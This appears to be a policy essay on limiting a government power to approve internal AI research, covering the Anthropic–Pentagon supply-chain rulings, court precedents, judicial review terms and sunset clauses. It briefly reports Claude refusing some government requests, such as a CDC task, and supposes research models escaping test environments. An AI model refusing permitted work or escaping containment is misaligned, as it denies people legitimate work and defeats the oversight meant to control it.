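| Whose sabotage does the law cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
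| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, and nothing urgent excused the omission | Yes, after prompt notice of the exclusion and the reasons for it |
| Was there a real risk? | None specific to Anthropic's technology | Yes, because Claude's restrictions had already blocked government tasks |

The different laws explain the first row, but the rest of the disagreement is about how far to trust the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon was unsure whether Claude would perform, while Lin wanted some reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin examined one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's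 terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure about Claude. Lin noted that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

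The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also help an official abuse an approval power. If the government can lawfully exclude a company for refusing an "essential" term, an official can turn a demand into a formal term and then punish the company for refusing it. But the D.C. Circuit was judging the government as a customer, which has a lot of freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin distinguished that role from the government's power to regulate, and thought the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was a use of that power. Refusing to let a lab train a model would also be regulation, so the lab should have a stronger case than Anthropic had as a contractor.

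On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

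The case was still open in November. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but not forbid contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Lin also rejected Trump's order to the rest of the government.

### Ralls, Xiaomi and Hesai

Courts have ruled against the government in security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a constitutional right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, though Ralls didn't get to keep the wind farms.

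Xiaomi had more success in court. In January 2021 the Pentagon labelled the Chinese phone maker a military company, which would have forced American investors to sell their shares in it. The evidence included the company's investment in 5G and AI and a Chinese state award to its founder. A federal judge found this evidence far too weak and blocked the label that March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May.

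In August 2026, Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, won a similar case because the Pentagon hadn't let it respond to the evidence before labeling it. But according to Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit left the label in place while sending it back to the Pentagon for reconsideration.

| Company | What the government did | Wait for a favourable ruling | What the company got |
|---|---|---|---|
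| Ralls | Ordered it to sell its projects | About 21 months | The unclassified evidence and a chance to reply |
| Xiaomi | Labelled it a military company | 57 days | A block on the label, which the Pentagon then dropped |
| Anthropic, in California | Banned it from federal work | 27 days | A block on the ban |
| Anthropic, in the D.C. Circuit | Excluded it from Pentagon systems | None so far | Nothing so far |

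Companies seem to do best in court when officials skip a required step or have almost no evidence. A careful official can avoid both mistakes, so these cases offer less protection against a well-prepared abuse. Companies also wait a long time for rulings, given how fast the AI industry moves.

### The surveillance court

Congress could instead send AI cases to a special court that is used to handling secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved secret surveillance since the late 1970s and normally hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications.

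That figure makes the court look more compliant than it is. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about 24% of the applications it handled over three months. According to fuller figures from the federal courts, in 2017 the court rejected 26 of 1,614 applications in full and 50 in part, and changed 391 others.

The greater weakness is that the court hears only one side. It approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. Nobody in the courtroom had a reason to look for these problems. In an AI case, the lab could point them out if its lawyers were allowed to see the evidence.

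### Requests without an order

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to. A court would have trouble reviewing that request because judges can usually review only final decisions, and an informal request such as a phone call rarely counts as one.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) gives companies some protection. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. Judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

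OpenAI could have made a reasonable argument on several of these points. Commerce had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, and one source said officials had warned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. But *Vullo* protects speech, and the officials' stated concern was security testing. The ruling would help a lab much more if an official threatened to hold up its research unless its chatbot stopped criticising the president.

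Abuse would still be difficult to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint about government pressure on social media companies because the users who sued couldn't trace their harm to particular officials. The NRA gained little from *Vullo*. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

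Officials who make threats in public are easier to challenge in court. Hegseth announced his ban on doing business with Anthropic in a social media post. Lin treated the post as a final decision that she could review, and used the insults in it as evidence of retaliation. A more discreet official would give a judge much less to review or use as evidence.

### Is training a model speech?

A lab would have far stronger rights against an approval requirement if training a model counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must go to court quickly and prove that a film is unprotected, and that any ban before the court rules must be brief. If those rules covered training runs, the Constitution would already require much of what a good approval law needs.

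The law on this is unsettled. In the 1990s a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption software, and a federal appeals court held that source code could be protected speech. That court later withdrew the opinion, but another reached a similar conclusion in 2000. But in 2025, a Florida judge declined at an early stage of a case to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

Internal work is a harder case than release. A lab could argue that a writer's draft is protected before anyone reads it, and that officials shouldn't be able to stop someone from making something they couldn't ban. The government could reply that a training run is an industrial process, and that agents breaking into a computer network are not expressing an opinion. Courts would probably uphold a rule about containment or hacking ability, because it concerns what a system does. A rule about a model's political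 views would be much more likely to fail, even if it applied only inside the company.

### Terms of review

Congress can't rely on judges to extend speech law in this way, so an approval statute should set its own terms for judicial review.

1. Officials may defend a refusal in court only on the written reasons they gave with it. The Pentagon first told Lin that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but later argued only that the company might tamper with future versions.
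2. The court must rule within ten days. In the earlier example of a lab that loses $40 million a day, cutting the court's time from 20 days to ten would lower the most an official could extract from $1.36 billion to $960 million.
3. The company's lawyers must be able to see secret evidence. Federal judges can already see it, but lawyers need security clearances, which the government controls. Officials should therefore have to clear a group of independent lawyers in advance. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have worked with secret evidence this way for years.
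4. A judge may grant interim relief, which is temporary permission while the case continues. It could cover only part of the work, for example by letting agents run experiments on computers with no internet connection.
5. The agency must prove that it followed the law and that its evidence supports each ground for refusal. The company must prove only facts about its own systems, as in the draft clause.
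6. The same terms apply whichever law officials use to stop internal AI work. Otherwise they could avoid them with another export-control letter.
7. If a court finds a refusal unlawful, the government pays a fixed sum for each day of delay. A claim for money usually keeps a case alive after officials withdraw an order, so a future Legion could still get a ruling.

Interim relief poses the greatest safety risk of these, because a judge might release an unsafe system. The usual test also favours the government, as the D.C. Circuit's decision in April showed. A lab's losses look merely financial when officials describe the alternative as a catastrophe. As a compromise, a refusal could stay in force for the full ten days but lapse if the court hadn't ruled by then. This would give the agency a strong reason to hand over its evidence quickly, but a slow judge could let dangerous work begin. Congress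 might allow one short extension for the gravest risks.

### Judges and safety evidence

Critics of this kind of review can fairly say that judges don't understand AI well enough to overrule a safety regulator. Most judges couldn't tell whether a model is likely to escape its test environment, and the people who build the models often disagree about it.

A judge could see many abuses without that skill, such as an official giving no reasons, skipping a required step, asking for a favour or treating two similar labs differently. Lin found several such faults in the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. The law also required officials to consider milder measures, and she found no sign that they had.

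Judges can test some technical claims too. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's experts said under oath that a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change, that the company can't reach it there, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim, so Lin could assess the dispute without having to understand how Claude works.

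Courts offer much less protection when qualified experts disagree. The Supreme Court said in a 1983 nuclear waste case that courts must be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field. If half the experts think a new research model might escape and half don't, a judge will probably uphold a refusal, and should. A judge who finds a legal fault could also return the decision to the agency with a deadline of a few days, instead of approving the work. But because courts defer on disputed science, an official who wants to punish a lab could wait for a project that divides the experts and refuse it.

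## Do sunset clauses end powers that governments want to keep?

Judges rule on one refusal at a time, so they can't decide whether an approval power is still worth having. Congress can decide that, but it may never take up the question. A sunset clause sets a date on which a law or power ends unless Congress renews it. In the United States, such clauses have rarely ended a power that the president was determined to keep. More often they have given Congress a chance to change one. In 2023, a sunset clause also ended a safety programme that the House had just voted 409 to 1 to keep.

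### Who has to win the vote

A permanent power lasts until Congress repeals it. A president who wants to keep it can veto the repeal, and 34 senators are enough to block the two-thirds vote in each house needed to override the veto.

To keep a power that has a sunset clause, the president needs Congress to renew it. That takes a majority of the House and usually 60 senators, because most bills need that many to end debate. So 218 representatives, or usually 41 senators, can end the power by refusing to vote for renewal.

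Sunset clauses work only if the people who renew a power aren't the ones who use it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. About 50 emergencies were in force by 2025.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and two years later Congress changed the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.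 The yearly expiry of emergencies had become a formality, and the expiry of an AI approval power that the president or the regulator could renew would probably become a formality too.

### Fifty-three renewals

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), or about once every 17 months. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, and Congress restored it both times.

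The latest renewal lasts only until 11 December 2026. Congress put it in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the law, covers the act in one sentence, among extensions for grain inspection, passport fees and flood insurance. Members could vote against the renewal only by voting against funding the government, so these majorities are very weak evidence of how many members support the act.

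Congress did let some of the act's powers expire in 1953, when it renewed three of the original seven titles and dropped the other four. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans (Taxpayers for Common Sense lists them). But the government was not trying to keep these powers, since the Korean War was ending and President Eisenhower had already started lifting the price and wage controls.

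A temporary power can also become permanent. Congress added the president's power to block foreign takeovers to the Defense Production Act in 1988, and the power lapsed with the act in 1990. When Congress restored the act in 1991, it exempted the takeover power from future expiry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) lists this power among the few parts of the act that Congress has made permanent. Trump later used it to get the golden share in US Steel. Other renewals widened the meaning of "national defense", which let presidents use the act for more purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

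### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a warrant. This includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

When the law next came up for renewal, in April 2026, House leaders failed to pass a five-year extension, and then the 18-month one that Trump had demanded, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Congress instead passed a short extension, then a second that lasted until 12 June. Republicans and Democrats did not reach a deal by then, and the law lapsed for the first time (Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026)).

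Members had argued for years about whether agencies should need a warrant to search Americans' messages, but a personnel decision was the main cause of the lapse. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). This is probably the best argument for a sunset clause on an AI approval power. Members who distrusted the person about to oversee a power could withhold it, which they could not have done with a permanent law.

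The lapse did not stop the surveillance, though. Every year the surveillance court approves a certification that sets the scope of the collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court had approved the latest one in March, and that the law lets collection continue until a certification expires. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law's end date.

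Before the deadline, supporters of renewal warned that surveillance would "go dark" to press members of Congress into accepting a bill without reforms, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. The Brennan Center wants a warrant requirement, but it was right about the March 2027 date. Because of the grace period, the deadline passed without any visible effect, and the urgency faded. An unnamed House Republican complained to the Washington Examiner that the continuing collection made renewal much harder (*Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse*).

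In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Some supporters wanted to attach it to the yearly defence bill before the new Congress arrived in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). In early December it was still possible that Congress would pass nothing by 17 March, in which case a sunset clause would have ended a power that the president and the agencies wanted.

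The sunset clause also let lawmakers themselves make renewal conditional on other demands. In April, Republican hardliners attached a ban on a government digital currency to the House's renewal bill, which caused the bill to fail in the Senate, WYSU (2026) reported. The failed bill also included prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse of the surveillance.

### Section 215 and the independent counsel

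Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act expired for good on 15 March 2020, after Congress had renewed it several times. It let the FBI demand business records in national security investigations, and for years the NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Both houses passed versions of another renewal, but the Justice Department objected to privacy protections that the Senate had added, Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill. The NSA had already shut down its phone records programme. The FBI could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before it expired, and it kept other tools, such as grand jury subpoenas.

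The independent counsel law of 1978 let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials. It lapsed in 1992, Congress revived it in 1994, and it expired for the last time on 30 June 1999. By then it had hurt presidents of both parties. The Justice Department opposed renewal, and so did Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who had investigated President Clinton.

Neither clause ended a power that the president was fighting to keep. Trump had turned against renewing the surveillance powers, and presidents were the independent counsel's main targets.

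An AI approval power would bind a few very rich companies, which could lobby the 41 senators needed to block its renewal. But any president who had learned to use the power to get favours would have a reason to keep it. A sunset clause could therefore be more likely to end a regulator that had only enforced safety rules than one that had abused its position, because the first might have fewer powerful defenders.

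### The chemical plants

From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security regulated security at plants that held chemicals terrorists might want. The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. Two days earlier, the Senate had failed to take up a two-year extension that the House had passed almost unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had objected. He argued that the rules favoured big businesses by making it harder for new companies to enter the market, Press Herald reported. Chemical industry groups wanted the programme renewed, which fits Paul's complaint but would also make sense if they thought the rules worked.

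About 3,300 high-risk plants were no longer bound by the rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect them or enforce their security plans. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist database, and it estimated that after four months plants had made access decisions about 36,000 people without that check. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* also reports the agency's estimate that at least 200 new plants had acquired dangerous chemicals.

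CISA wanted the programme back, so it had a reason to stress the losses. The programme's checks had found only a little over ten people with possible terrorist ties since they began, so a gap of a few weeks might have done no harm. But two years later Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

The chemical rules stopped the day their law expired, while the surveillance law had a nine-month grace period. An AI approval law could end immediately or after a grace period, depending on what Congress writes about orders already in force.

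### Licensing boards and state agencies

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how often federal sunset clauses end a power. The cases above aren't a representative sample, because people remember them for being unusually important or contentious. Evidence from the states is more systematic, and some of it concerns licences.

Most US states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s, often aimed at occupational licensing boards. In a 2015 article in the Labor Department's *Monthly Labor Review*, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched for every occupation that a state had stopped licensing over about 40 years. They found only eight, and states later restored some of those licences. The study covered licences in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of sunset clauses alone. Still, if regular reviews had often ended licensing, the study should have found many more cases.

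Sunset clauses have had more effect in Texas, where they apply to whole agencies. The state reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years, and each one closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Since 1977 the legislature has closed about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 others. Staff examine each agency and the public can comment before the vote, whereas Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in one line of a spending law. The Texas figures suggest a sunset clause has more effect when a real review comes with it, although a legislature can close a small board without upsetting many people.

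A sunset clause may also make a power easier to create. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and found that those with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. Members might accept an AI approval power because it is temporary, and later members might renew it for decades.

### Three ways for an internal gate to expire

Congress could end the whole law on a fixed date, tie its survival to evidence, or give each order its own end date.

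| | How soon could it stop an abuse? | Could it end useful protection by accident? | How could officials get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date for the law | Not until the date | Yes, if Congress is deadlocked | Issue long orders just before the date |
| Expiry tied to evidence | When the condition fails | Yes, if the condition is badly chosen | Influence the measurement |
| Separate expiry of each order | Within weeks, for one company | Yes, but only for one project | Renew the order again and again |

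A fixed end date is the simplest kind of sunset clause and the hardest to argue about. The law would need to end the power itself, along with every order made under it. Ending only the agency's authorization for funding would do very little, since Congress gave about $516 billion in 2024 to programmes whose authorizations had expired. A sunset clause in an approval law also wouldn't affect other powers, such as export controls, or Executive Order 14409, which sets no end date for its model framework.

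If a power's expiry depended on evidence, a condition such as "until automated research is safe" would start an endless dispute, and officials might control the tests that settle it. Congress could instead choose a condition that is easy to check. For example, the law could suspend the agency's power to object if the agency is 30 days late with its yearly figures. But a president who disliked safety rules could then end them by telling the agency to publish nothing, so an auditor outside the president's control would have to publish the figures.

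Giving each objection its own expiry date suits some objections better than others. If the agency objects because it predicts a catastrophe, its evidence may be out of date in a month, so the objection could lapse after 30 days unless an outside evaluator agrees to renew it. The yearly emergency notices show why the agency shouldn't renew its own orders. But if the agency objects to a fault, such as agents being able to reach the internet, the objection should last until the company fixes it, because the fault is just as dangerous after 30 days.

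### What Congress should have to see

An expiry date gives legislators a good opportunity for oversight, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) said of Section 702, but only if they can tell how officials have used the power. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024. Two years later, supporters and critics couldn't agree on what the reported numbers showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*. An approval law should therefore define its statistics before the first application arrives.

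Counts of refusals alone would be misleading. Suppose that in one year companies send the agency 48 notices and it formally objects to two, or about 4%. That looks restrained. But if companies withdrew another ten after an official telephoned, the agency stopped 12 of the 48, which is 25%. The yearly report should cover at least:

- objections, with the legal ground for each;
- notices that companies withdrew or changed after contact with officials;
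- the median and the longest delay, including time spent answering requests for information;
- court challenges and their results.

Because there are only about five leading labs, even these figures could reveal one company's research plans to another. The agency could give Congress the details immediately and publish them six months later.

An outside audit would have to examine approvals as well as refusals. An agency that never objects may have frightened companies into being careful, or it may be approving everything without review, and the number of refusals would be zero in both cases. The Government Accountability Office could re-examine a random sample of files. It works for Congress, and the president can't fire its head. It would need to hire people who understand AI research, and they are scarce.

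A recorded vote on the power alone is harder to guarantee, because one Congress can't bind the next, and a later one could extend the law in a single line of a spending bill. The law could at least guarantee a renewal bill a vote in both houses, with limited debate and no unrelated amendments. Congress already uses such fast-track rules for some trade agreements and for overturning regulations. These rules would have prevented one senator from blocking the chemical programme's renewal and kept digital currencies out of the surveillance bill.

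The fast track would make accidental lapses rarer, but it would also let 51 senators, rather than 60, renew a power that officials had abused. It still seems worth having, because accidental lapses and riders did more damage in these cases than narrow majorities did.

### How long is two years?

Two years is a long time for a rule about AI research to stay in force, even though it would be short for an ordinary law. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, developers will need only a ninth as much computing power to reach the same capability when the law expires as when it took effect. A threshold based on training operations could become outdated long before Congress had to review it.

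An abusive regulator could also gain a lot of leverage in two years. In the earlier example, companies make two dozen internal decisions a year worth up to $140 million each, which would give officials up to $6.7 billion in leverage before the law expired. A six-month term would cut that to about $1.7 billion.

But frequent votes make it more likely that a good law will lapse by accident. Suppose, to invent another number, that each renewal has a 10% chance of failing because of a rider or a deadlock. Over two years, a law that needs one vote at the end has a 10% chance of lapsing this way, while a law that needs a vote every six months has a chance of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, because any of its four votes could fail.

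Congress could partly avoid this choice by giving parts of the law different terms. The duties to contain AI agents and to disclose automated research could be permanent, because they give officials less to bargain with. The power to object, which is most open to abuse, could end after two years. Congress could also require a review of the thresholds every six months, without making the rest of the law depend on the result.

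The expiry date also matters. Himes and others wanted to renew Section 702 before newly elected members arrived, and the Defense Production Act now expires during a year-end budget negotiation. A law passed in mid-2027 could instead expire on 30 June 2029. By then, the Congress elected in 2028 would have had six months to read the audit, and the next president would have been in office for five months.

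The law could still lapse at the worst possible time, such as the week a company hands its research over to AI agents. To guard against this, Congress could decide in advance that existing objections to proven faults stay in force for 60 days after the law ends, while officials may not make new ones. That is much shorter than the nine months the surveillance agencies got, and it gives officials nothing new to bargain with. Extending the whole law by 60 days whenever either house has passed a renewal would have kept the chemical programme running a little longer, but the courts would probably reject such a rule, because under *Chadha* one house can't change the law by itself.

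Companies would also time their projects around the expiry date. If a lab expects the power to lapse in June, and waiting costs it $10 million a day, it can delay its riskiest project by two weeks, at a cost of $140 million, and start it in July without a review. The permanent containment rules would still apply to that project, but nobody could object to it beforehand.
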